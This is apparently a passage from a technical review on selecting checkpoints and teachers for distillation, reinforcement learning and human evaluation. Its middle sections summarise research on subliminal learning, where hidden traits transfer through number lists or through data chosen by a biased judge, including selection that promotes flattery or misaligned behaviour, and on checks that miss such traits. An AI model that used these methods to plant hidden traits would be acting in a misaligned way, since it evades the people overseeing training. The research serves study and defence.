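A student can't learn anything from a teacher identical to it, because the KL divergence between them is zero. This is a problem with choosing the teacher most similar to the student, which a team with several possible teachers might do on the theory that the student will learn from it most easily.

Acikgoz and colleagues tested this rule on three Qwen students, each with a choice of three larger Qwen teachers. They measured reverse KL before distillation, trained every pair, and compared the result from the teacher with the smallest value with the best result available. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost:

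| Rule for choosing the teacher | 0.6B student | 1.7B student | 4B student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest initial reverse KL, after 200 steps | 1.35 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Smallest initial reverse KL, after 260 steps | 1.67 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Largest reinforceable fraction, after 200 steps | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest reinforceable fraction, after 260 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reinforceable fraction is the share of the student's own tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does. It can differ greatly between teachers with the same reverse KL. Suppose a student writes ten tokens. One teacher gives nine of them a slightly higher probability than the student does, with a log-ratio (student over teacher) of −0.1 each, but gives the tenth a much lower probability, with a log-ratio of 4.9. The average log-ratio, which estimates the reverse KL, is 0.4, and the reinforceable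 fraction is 90%. Another teacher that gives all ten tokens a somewhat lower probability, with a log-ratio of 0.4 each, has the same average but a fraction of zero.

The team cautions that its better rule, choosing the teacher with the largest fraction, meant choosing the smallest teacher in all three cases, so always choosing the smallest would have done exactly as well. The losses from the reverse KL rule are also uncertain, because the two smaller students had only one run per teacher. With the 4B student, which the team trained three times with each teacher, results for the same pair typically varied by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

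The same question applies to choosing among checkpoints of one teacher. The 1.7B student reached 28.0% accuracy when distilled from the checkpoint with the smallest reverse KL, and 29.8% when distilled from the one with the largest reinforceable fraction. The second checkpoint was also the last one saved, after the most reinforcement learning, and this was again a single run. These results are weak evidence against choosing teachers by reverse KL, but they give no sign that the rule helps.

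### Human raters can reward likeness too

Human raters won't necessarily notice that the chosen student is a shallow copy of its teacher. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

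Targeted tests gave a different picture. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, broad imitation made the models worse than they had been before any fine-tuning:

| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. With the most imitation data, this rose to 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. Word overlap with ChatGPT's answers rose from 19.5 to 42.5, compared with 49.2 for ChatGPT's second answer. One imitation model's reply to a technical question had the same tidy structure as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

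A team that chose among these models by word overlap would have picked the one trained on the most imitation data. Human ratings would have given the team little reason to object, because the ratings levelled off as the data grew, while accuracy on the factual test declined. The ratings were partly justified, since the untuned models often failed to follow instructions at all and users would notice the imitation models' improvement. But the raters missed errors that take expertise or time to check.

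These models are small and old, and the stronger results from Liu and colleagues show that distillation can pass on real ability. Imitation also worked well in the 2023 experiments on a narrow task when the training questions resembled the test. Some of the imitated style was useful too, since models trained on more imitation data learned to decline certain requests as ChatGPT did, and so produced less toxic text.

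### Traits that travel through unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait from text that contains no visible trace of it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, follow the same procedure. They instruct a teacher to love cats, ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard replies that contain anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a student on the remaining replies. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but doesn't receive the instruction. In one of their settings, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time.

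A small calculation shows why a shared starting point can matter. Let the student's weights be θ₀ and the teacher's θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

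δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any text, including lists of numbers, therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change in weights, and usually moves it some way towards it. Two models that start from unrelated weights have no such guarantee.

The calculation doesn't predict how strongly a trait will show in the student's answers. It also assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights, but in most experiments it comes from the teacher's instructions. Researchers still disagree about how the trait passes to the student. One proposal, described by Feng and colleagues, is that the instruction acts like a constant push on the model's internal activity, which the student learns to reproduce. Another is that the effect comes from the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues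 (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that hiding those positions during training eliminates the effect.

How much of a trait passes from teacher to student varies widely. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in eight more kinds of training task. In one of them, summarisation, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

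The training method also affects transfer, but findings conflict on how. Nief and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks (the rank sets how many weights LoRA adds) and vanished when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artifact of LoRA. In November, Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, and found that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists, the student named the cat 87% of the time at the lowest rank and 3% of the time when all the weights were trained.

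But large add-ons also acquired the preference when the team penalised big changes in the weights, and training all the weights could pass it on, given far more data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which implants the trait in the teacher's internal activity instead of its instructions, also finds that LoRA isn't necessary. The later results make it unlikely that the transfer is purely an artifact of LoRA, though LoRA clearly makes it easier. O'Neill and colleagues used LoRA for most of their runs.

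A check for inherited traits can easily miss them. Nief and colleagues trained students to prefer wolves using Qwen's standard system prompt, the hidden text that tells the model what it is. At one rank, half of the answers mentioned a wolf with the prompt, but only 13% did without it, close to the 9% for an untrained model. Asking students directly about their preferences can also fail. Many of the students that Feng and colleagues trained answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, but mentioned their preferred animal in short stories and other everyday answers.

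### Selection as a route for hidden traits

In all these experiments, the student acquires the trait through training. No published experiment appears to test whether choosing among finished checkpoints can introduce a trait. In the closest work, a biased model chooses the training material, and the student then learns from it.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* introduced one such method for existing collections of answer pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The method scores each pair by how much a hidden instruction would strengthen a model's leaning towards the preferred answer, and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used it to select data that would promote flattery or misaligned behaviour. Training on the selected pairs increased the targeted trait in all five students, including four unrelated to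 the model used for selection, so using a different base model does not protect against this kind of selection.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary practice by letting a judge choose among the student's own outputs. An unbiased student wrote five number lists for each prompt. The judge, another copy of the same model, computed how much more probable each list became when the judge was instructed to love a certain animal. The highest-scoring list became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Training on these pairs increased the student's preference for the animal, and training on the reversed pairs reduced it, although the results were uneven across the three animals.

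Reinforcement learning can transmit a judge's preference in the same way. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of numbers or invented words, and rewarded each list according to the probability a judge model assigned it. They compared pairs of runs whose judges preferred different animals. Of the 46 combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair tested, 17 showed a reliable shift towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward on which the judges differed. Judges that favoured rude or harsh answers could also pass on those leanings.

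Choosing a checkpoint conveys much less information than any of these. Magistrali and colleagues trained on up to 30,000 labelled pairs, counting one bit per pair. Picking one of 20 checkpoints conveys at most log₂(20), or about 4.3, bits and doesn't change any candidate's weights. If a metric's correlation with a hidden trait is only 0.05, then under the normal model, picking the best of 20 shifts the trait by an average of 0.05 × 1.87, or about 0.09, standard deviations. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to create a strong trait that the candidates lack.

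The risk is greater when the candidates have already absorbed a trait to different degrees. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same number lists, and the students named the cat 3% or 87% of the time, depending on the training method. If a team had both in its pool and chose by similarity to the teacher, nobody has reported which one it would pick. It would be straightforward to test this by scoring these students on held-out number lists, picking the one closest to the teacher, and measuring the trait in its everyday answers.

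### Similarity through a model judge

A team that distrusts imitation metrics may turn to a model judge, but the judge's scores can also reward similarity. The reward in Kim and Choi's experiments does this explicitly because it is based on the probability the judge assigns to a text, which makes it an imitation metric with the judge as the reference. Judges that write a grade or name a winner don't compute likeness directly, but the known faults of model judges listed by Magistrali and colleagues include self-preference, giving too much credit to similar style, and favouring answers that resemble the judge's training data.

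A modest bias of this kind can change which student is chosen. Suppose student A gets 70% of questions right and writes like the judge, while student B gets 75% right and writes differently. The judge passes every correct answer, but also passes 40% of wrong answers in its own style and 10% of other wrong answers. A's pass rate is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 82%, and B's is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 77.5%, so the judge ranks the less accurate student first.

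If the judge is related to the teacher, its scores will also tend to correlate with a measure of closeness to that teacher. A team that tests an imitation metric against such a judge may take a high correlation as evidence that the metric measures quality, when both scores partly reflect the student's resemblance to the teacher.

It is hard to separate likeness from quality in real data. Gudibande and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare their imitation models with ChatGPT. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT's answers. That stronger preference could be bias, since the same company made both models, but GPT-4 may also have caught more of the imitation models' errors. Testing GPT-4 on answers with known errors, written in both styles, would distinguish these explanations.

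Using a judge from another model family should reduce the problem. Kim and Choi detected no transfer of hidden preferences when the judge and student came from different families, although those judges changed the student in other ways. For a distilled model, the judge should be unrelated to both the teacher and the student, since the student's style comes partly from the teacher.

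## Which behaviours reach human raters and later training

Raters can judge only the behaviours that appear in the answers they see. The chosen checkpoint usually generates most of those answers, so raters are more likely to miss behaviours it rarely shows.

### What four answers can show

Suppose a checkpoint shows some behaviour with probability p each time it answers a prompt, and raters compare four independent answers. The chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour is

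1 − (1 − p)^4

A ranking also needs a contrast. If all four answers have the same fault, ranking them reveals nothing about how much people mind it. The chance that some of the answers show the behaviour and others don't is

1 − (1 − p)^4 − p^4

| Probability per answer | At least one of four | Some but not all four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
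| 95% | over 99.9% | 18.5% |
| 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

Rankings therefore give as little information about a fault in 99.9% of answers as about a good habit in 0.1% of them. Showing raters more answers per prompt doesn't help much with very rare behaviours. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at most nine answers per prompt, and even a set of nine has only a 0.9% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of answers.

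Selecting checkpoints by held-out loss can make a useful behaviour rarer. Suppose two checkpoints differ only in how often they respond to ambiguous requests with a clarifying question, which is 5% of the time for A and 0.1% for B. If the reference answers contain no clarifying questions, A's loss is higher by about 0.05 per answer, or 0.00025 per token over 200 tokens, so the team picks B. With four answers to each of 1,000 ambiguous prompts, raters then see a clarifying question on about four prompts, instead of the roughly 185 they would have seen with A.

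### From missing comparisons to the trained model

A reward model trained on B's answers has about four prompts from which to learn that people like clarifying questions, so its score for such questions will depend mainly on what it learned from other comparisons. If raters usually marked down short replies that left the request unanswered, the reward model may well score clarifying questions low too.

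Even a perfect reward model would leave B at a disadvantage, because the training penalises drift from the starting checkpoint. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward divided by c, minus the KL divergence from the starting model, so a larger c keeps the model closer to its starting point. If one behaviour earns Δ more reward than the alternative, maximising this objective multiplies that behaviour's starting odds by e^(Δ/c). If this factor is 20, clarifying questions rise from 5% to 51% of replies to ambiguous requests when training starts from A, but only from 0.1% to 2% when it starts from B.

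A team can fix some of this by collecting fresh comparisons as the model changes, as DeepMind did in its second round of tower building in the Playhouse. That works for a behaviour that training has already made more common. But a team sampling again from B itself would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one clarifying question.

Including other models' answers is more direct. If one of the four answers comes from A and three come from B, the chance that raters see a clarifying question rises from 0.4% to 5.3%. People can also write answers that none of the checkpoints would give. These answers give the reward model examples to learn from, but B still asks a clarifying question only 0.1% of the time when reinforcement learning begins, so the team would also need to fine-tune B on some of the preferred answers or start from A.

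A team can also try to get more variety out of the chosen model. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, have a model write five solutions to each coding problem in sequence, each time showing it its earlier attempts and asking for a different one. They then fine-tune the model on all five solutions without the earlier attempts in the prompt. On the coding benchmark HumanEval+, this raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 100 attempts from 85.1% to 96.0%, but single-attempt accuracy fell from 75.7% to 73.5%. Fithian and colleagues tested this only on code, but a team could use the same kind of prompt to give raters four meaningfully different answers.

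### Coverage

A model does well at best-of-N sampling if a good answer is somewhere among the N. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study why cross-entropy, which is the held-out loss added up over a whole answer, can fail to predict this. They measure coverage by drawing answers from the reference distribution and recording how often

(reference's probability of the answer) / (checkpoint's probability of the answer) ≥ N

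Cov_N is the share of reference answers that the checkpoint gives at most 1/N as often as the reference does, so a lower value is better despite the name. It counts only these severe misses, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of the reference-to-checkpoint probability ratio over all reference answers.

The two can disagree about which checkpoint is better. Suppose every question has one right answer and the reference always gives it:

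| | Checkpoint C | Checkpoint D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the right answer | 5% on every question | 100% on nine questions in ten, 0.0045% on the tenth |
| Loss per answer (here equal to the KL) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Cov_100 | 0% | 10% |
| Accuracy with one attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Accuracy with the best of 100 attempts | 99.4% | 90.0% |

A team that will show users a single answer should choose D, which has the lower loss. If the next stage makes 100 attempts and a program picks out the correct one, C is better even though its loss is three times as high.

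Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. They also prove an upper limit on how bad coverage can be for a given KL divergence:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1)

The limit is 28% for D and 83% for C, although the true values are 10% and zero. It is even less useful for long answers, because the KL adds up over tokens and can push the limit above 100%. Coverage doesn't have to get worse with length. The paper's main theorem shows that ordinary next-token training can improve coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, without the same dependence on length, so a checkpoint with a high loss on long answers may still have good coverage.

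In an experiment with a graph reasoning task, KL divergence to the reference kept falling during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. The two predicted success about equally well when the model had a few attempts, but coverage was the better predictor when it had many.

A team usually can't measure coverage directly, because it doesn't know the reference's probabilities unless the reference is a teacher model. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament among a few candidate checkpoints, based on stand-ins for coverage that a team can measure without those probabilities. For example, a team could count the held-out answers to which a rival checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability as the candidate does. In the graph task, the tournament picked checkpoints with higher best-of-N success than the lowest-KL ones. It still judges checkpoints by reference answers, so it can't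 help if none of those answers are good.

Plain held-out loss can also be a reasonable guide to coverage when the references are varied. Fithian and colleagues chose their checkpoints by loss on held-out solutions, then checked the choice. On HumanEval+, the second epoch had both the lowest loss and the highest success rate within 100 attempts, at 96.3%. The first and third epochs reached 95.7% and 95.5%, so choosing either would have lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point.

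### Reinforcement learning needs successes and failures

The theory of coverage is clearest for best-of-N sampling, but reinforcement learning has a similar requirement. In GRPO, which most of the following studies use, the model writes a group of answers to each problem and a program scores them. Training then makes the better answers in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem, just as raters learn nothing about a fault that all four answers share.

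*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) calculates how low a model's success rate can fall before most groups of answers give it nothing to learn from. If each answer succeeds with probability p, all eight answers in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^8. This exceeds one half when p is below 8.3%, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails.

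Clay and colleagues tested how the starting probability of a behaviour affects training by rewarding models only for writing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B wrote it about 3.5% of the time before training and learned the task after 40 steps without visible progress. Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and never learned it. At those starting rates, about 25% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one success for Qwen2-7B, compared with about 4% for Qwen3-1.7B. The two models also differ in size and version, so the failure may not be due to the starting rate alone. But training also failed after the team used fine-tuning to make the quotation almost impossible, and the model learned quickly after they made it more common.

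Clay and colleagues argue that this limit applies only to all-or-nothing rewards. If a reward also gives credit for getting closer to the right answer, for example by counting how many characters are wrong, a model can learn a behaviour it almost never showed at the start.

### Held-out loss beats task accuracy

The largest study of how to choose a starting checkpoint for reinforcement learning supports using an imitation metric. Kang and colleagues used more than a million GPU hours to fine-tune models on worked mathematics solutions and then train them with GRPO. In one setting with Llama3-8B, accuracy after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning.

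They then compared three predictors. The candidates in the first two columns of the table differ in how many examples and epochs they trained on. Those in the last two trained on different selections of examples, such as the shortest or longest. The figures are rank correlations between predicted and actual results after reinforcement learning.

| Measured after SFT | Llama, amount of training | Mistral, amount of training | Llama, choice of examples | Mistral, choice of examples |
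| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Held-out loss clearly beat accuracy on the actual task. Under the normal model used earlier for best-of-N selection, a team choosing among 20 Llama checkpoints would have a selection gap of about 0.47 standard deviations if it selected by accuracy and 0.11 if it selected by loss.

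Some fine-tuning studies have found that loss can rise after the first epoch or two while answers keep improving. Kang and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising with more epochs even as held-out loss eventually rose, but models with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning. In one comparison, a model trained for eight epochs was more accurate before reinforcement learning than one trained for two epochs on the same data, but less accurate afterwards. A rise in loss is therefore a good reason to reject a checkpoint if it will go through reinforcement learning, but not if it will go straight to users.

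Kang and colleagues didn't use loss to compare models trained on different selections of data, because a single held-out set would resemble some training sets more than others. They advise discarding candidates that have both lower accuracy and higher loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64. That requires generating at least 64 answers to every test question, which takes a lot of compute when the answers are long.

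The choice of checkpoint also doesn't always matter. Fine-tuning made Qwen3-4B much more accurate before reinforcement learning, but its variants had similar accuracy afterwards. Kang and colleagues therefore left this model out of the table's comparisons, so the correlations only describe settings where results still differed after reinforcement learning. All the tests were in mathematics.

### How long to fine-tune first

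Aphale and Liu isolated the effect of training length by giving each checkpoint the same 400 steps of GRPO on coding problems. They did this for two models, with three random seeds each:

| SFT epochs | Qwen 3B: accuracy before | Qwen 3B: best pass@10 during | DeepSeek 6.7B: accuracy before | DeepSeek 6.7B: best pass@10 during |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 35.1% | 86.1% |
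| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 38.3% | 89.1% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 41.3% | 88.1% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 41.3% | 88.8% |

The Qwen checkpoint with the highest accuracy was the worst starting point for reinforcement learning, whereas longer fine-tuning did not harm DeepSeek. Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to the 8.3% threshold. DeepSeek's accuracy was always at least four times higher than that, while the longest-trained Qwen model fell below it early in reinforcement learning. This explains why the Qwen model couldn't recover, but it is a weaker explanation of why its accuracy declined, since it began at more than twice the threshold.

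The size of Qwen's decline is also uncertain. A more thorough evaluation, with 128 answers per problem instead of 20, put pass@10 after reinforcement learning at 59.7% for the one-epoch model and 55.3% for the 5.8-epoch model. The one-epoch model still scored higher, but by 4 points instead of 32. In this evaluation, reinforcement learning made every Qwen checkpoint worse.

Pass@64 would have been little help in choosing among the Qwen checkpoints, because it was between 90% and 93% for all of them before reinforcement learning. The entropy of their next-token probabilities was more informative, since checkpoints with higher entropy tended to do better after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

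Other studies have also found that very long fine-tuning leaves less room for improvement. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 1 to 32 epochs. Mathematics scores levelled off at around eight epochs, and scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked at two to four. The gains from reinforcement learning shrank for the models fine-tuned longest. The study used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, so the pattern isn't specific to GRPO.

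Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, compared a larger model of the same family after 2 and 32 epochs of training. The 32-epoch model was slightly more accurate on a single attempt (15.8% versus 15.2%), but less likely to be right at least once in several attempts (27.0% versus 30.5%). It also gained less from reinforcement learning. Its training loss was close to zero, so a team choosing by training loss would have picked it.

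The team restored much of the benefit of reinforcement learning for an over-trained checkpoint by averaging its weights with those of the original base model and resetting the internal units most responsible for its overconfidence. Another option is to change the fine-tuning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to the steps in example solutions that the model is likely to reuse when it works alone, and reports stronger final models on logic puzzles and mathematics.

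Stopping too early can be just as damaging. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to run code while it reasoned, then started separate reinforcement learning runs from epochs 1, 8 and 16. Only the run from epoch 8 was stable. At epoch 1, the model called the tool often but hadn't learned to use it well, and reinforcement learning amplified this poor tool use.

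The epoch-16 model failed even though its single-attempt accuracy was higher than the epoch-8 model's. The team attributes this partly to a mismatch between the program that generates the answers and the one that trains the model, which assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The mismatch was about five times as large for the epoch-16 model, which makes the updates less reliable. The team therefore chooses its starting checkpoint by pass@k and answer length rather than training loss.

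Two smaller projects give conflicting evidence about whether loss would have helped. *SignalReasoner* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model for mathematics in wireless communications. Its validation loss fell to 0.684, then rose to about 0.71 by the end of SFT. Starting from that final checkpoint gave noticeably worse results than starting from an earlier one, as Kang and colleagues would predict. But in *Towards Robust Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026), which is about driving, the best starting point had a relatively high SFT loss. The team had chosen it because it combined accuracy with variety over eight attempts.

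### Good scores that hide a poor starting point

A high score can also come from practising exactly what the test measures. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, trained models to answer questions that combine a memorised fact with one given in the prompt. One model practised the combined questions directly. The other learned the two skills separately:

| SFT on | Familiar kinds of question | Questions with unfamiliar relations |
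| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined questions | 90% | 18% |
| The two separate skills | 35% | 24% |

The first model gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning on combined questions, while the second gained a great deal and ended up well ahead on unfamiliar relations. A team that chose between them by accuracy on familiar questions would have picked the wrong one by a wide margin. It would presumably have made the same mistake using held-out loss on those questions.

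Varied fine-tuning data can improve a model's results after reinforcement learning even if it doesn't raise the model's score beforehand. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares models trained on solutions that take different routes with models trained on solutions that take similar ones. Before reinforcement learning, the models trained on varied solutions had a slightly lower average success rate, but they gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 54.7% of problems, compared with 46.9% for the others. In a test where one teacher wrote all the solutions, the models trained on varied solutions scored 3.4 to 6.2 points higher on pass@8 after the same reinforcement learning.

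Entropy doesn't always show which model is the better starting point for reinforcement learning either. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) trains one agent to predict only its own actions and another to predict the environment's responses as well. At four billion parameters, the two agents had similar benchmark scores and began reinforcement learning with similar reward and entropy, but the agent that had also learned to predict the environment's responses finished with the higher reward.

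A similar problem arises one stage earlier, when a team chooses a base model to fine-tune. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model and compared them in pairs. The model with lower perplexity was better after fine-tuning only 33% to 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Some of the models had trained mainly to fill in missing passages instead of predicting the next token, so ordinary perplexity probably understated how good they were. The model with lower perplexity on missing passages was better after fine-tuning 61% to 70% of the time.

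Loss did better in *Before They Can Solve* (2026), which measures it only on the decisive actions in recorded coding sessions. This loss ranked three base models in the same order as their scores on real software problems after identical fine-tuning (28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%). Three models would be in the right order by chance one time in six, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

### What carries over to human feedback

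Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks where a program marks the answers. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, selected 301 studies of how to run reinforcement learning for language models. Their passage on choosing the starting checkpoint cites Kang and colleagues, Aphale and Liu, and the study of tool use. None of these three studies collects human ratings.

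Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) address this question more directly in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, because they study training on preferences. They made six copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and trained each on a different kind of text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. All six then went through the same SFT. After SFT, the copies that had finished pretraining on web text and on safety-related text scored within about a point of each other on instruction following, general ability and refusing harmful requests.

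The next stage was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 in the safety-text copy. The same pattern appeared when the team used GRPO on a simple arithmetic task instead. No test of the two models' behaviour after SFT had predicted this. The effect nearly vanished when the team added the same amount of text to a model already trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so it may be small in fully pretrained models.

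However, every copy learned from the same 60,000 existing preference pairs. The experiment shows that similar checkpoints can respond differently to identical feedback, but it doesn't test how the feedback would differ if people compared each checkpoint's own answers. As with the Playhouse agents, testing that would require new human feedback for each starting checkpoint.

The results from automatic marking may only partly apply to training with a reward model. A reward model gives each answer a graded score, so groups of answers rarely tie, and the loss of signal that Aphale and Liu describe should be less common. Clay and colleagues' results suggest that a graded reward can teach behaviours that were almost absent at the start, but only if the reward is correct. A reward model is least likely to be correct about behaviours that raters never saw, so a poor choice of checkpoint could harm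 later training through incorrect rewards rather than a lack of signal.

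## Running and auditing a selection step

The six-step procedure below is for a team with about 20 candidate checkpoints, an imitation metric it can compute for all of them, and enough raters to judge five. No study appears to have tested the steps together, so the evidence for each step is separate.

### Step 1: write the rule down before seeing results

With 20 candidates and several scores for each, a team can find a reason to prefer almost any of them after the fact. A written rule makes this harder, and it makes any later exception visible. It should state:

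- which checkpoints are candidates, and what score removes one
- the minimum result on each test of behaviour
- the smallest difference between finalists that would matter, and how many ratings are needed to detect it
- which checkpoint to keep if raters see no clear difference
- what to do if no candidate qualifies

The last checkpoint is a reasonable default for a fine-tuned language model. In Chang and colleagues' maths results, selecting by validation accuracy beat the last checkpoint in 9 of 19 combinations of model and training setup and did worse in 10. For a robotics team, the policy it already uses is a better default, because the last checkpoint of a robot policy can be far from the best.

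*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends writing an analysis plan and calculating the sample size before collecting human ratings. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form for recording evaluation details, including the number of evaluators, their expertise and pay, and the statistical power of the sample.

### Step 2: use the metric to remove broken checkpoints

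O'Neill and colleagues kept a run in their analysis only if its held-out loss was lower than the untuned base model's. Of their 1,008 planned runs, 970 qualified. The other 38 all used LoRA at the highest learning rate in the study.

A generous cut-off on loss removes training failures but keeps checkpoints whose loss has risen slightly since the first epoch, which may well be the better models. The team should then stop ranking by loss, because loss correlates less strongly with quality among the remaining checkpoints. If reinforcement learning comes next, the team should give loss more weight, preferably together with pass@k.

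### Step 3: choose a varied shortlist and include a reject

Raters have little to choose between if they are given five nearly identical checkpoints. To find more varied candidates, a team can run every remaining checkpoint on the same few hundred prompts and record features such as answer length, refusals, clarifying questions and final answers. It can start the shortlist with the checkpoint that does best on the task, then repeatedly add the one that differs most on these measures from those already chosen. If the ratings will also be used to train a reward model, varied answers make the training data more informative.

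One or two places should go to checkpoints that the metric rejected, picked at random from those that still write readable answers. Otherwise, the team won't find out when the metric rejects a good model. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describe making this mistake with a data filter while building a Tamil language model. They had checked only how rarely one of its rules rejected clean text. When they read 41 passages that the rule had rejected, 37 were usable.

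If one in ten of the metric's rejections is a mistake, a team that includes one reject per round has a 65% chance of including a wrongly rejected checkpoint within ten rounds. With two per round, the chance is 88%.

### Step 4: score rollouts and rare decisive steps separately

The team should run each finalist so that it continues from its own earlier outputs, and should set separate minimum scores for decisive moments. If those scores are averaged with everything else, good small talk can offset a bad reply to someone in danger. The Standardised Test Suite shows how to start a rollout just before a decisive moment. If a robot team has only recordings, a score such as *RACE* is a partial substitute for rollouts.

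Random sampling is an inefficient way to test rare situations. If one conversation in 1,000 includes a message about self-harm, a sample of 1,000 conversations will contain about one. Writing a set of such messages is better, but the set can't be too small. A model that mishandles 10% of them has a 35% chance of getting through a ten-message test without a failure. With 29 messages, the chance is below 5%.

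Some evidence suggests that difficult cases are especially useful for choosing checkpoints. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores each checkpoint by its average reward on the training problems where the model was most uncertain. On mathematics benchmarks, this method matched or beat selection based on validation data.

### Step 5: have people judge the shortlist blind

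Raters should not know which checkpoint wrote an answer or which one scored best on the metric. The team should shuffle the order of the answers and use prompts not used in earlier steps. Some raters should know the subject well, since crowd workers can miss confident factual errors. The rating form should have space for comments, because a rater may notice a problem that none of the questions cover.

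A model judge can do some of this work, but one pass is not enough. Kumaresan and colleagues had Kimi K3 grade the same 100 replies four times, and it counted 57, 46, 49 and 52 as usable. They therefore averaged several passes and treated differences of a few points as unresolved.

### Step 6: check the metric against the judgments

Once the ratings are in, the team can calculate how well the metric correlates with human judgement among the finalists. The calculation should leave out the deliberately included rejects, because they could make the correlation look stronger than it is among close candidates.

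A single round provides very little evidence. With four finalists, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.70 to above 0.99. The team should therefore keep the results of every round. After ten rounds with four finalists each, a correlation of 0.5 within rounds would have a 95% interval of about 0.18 to 0.73.

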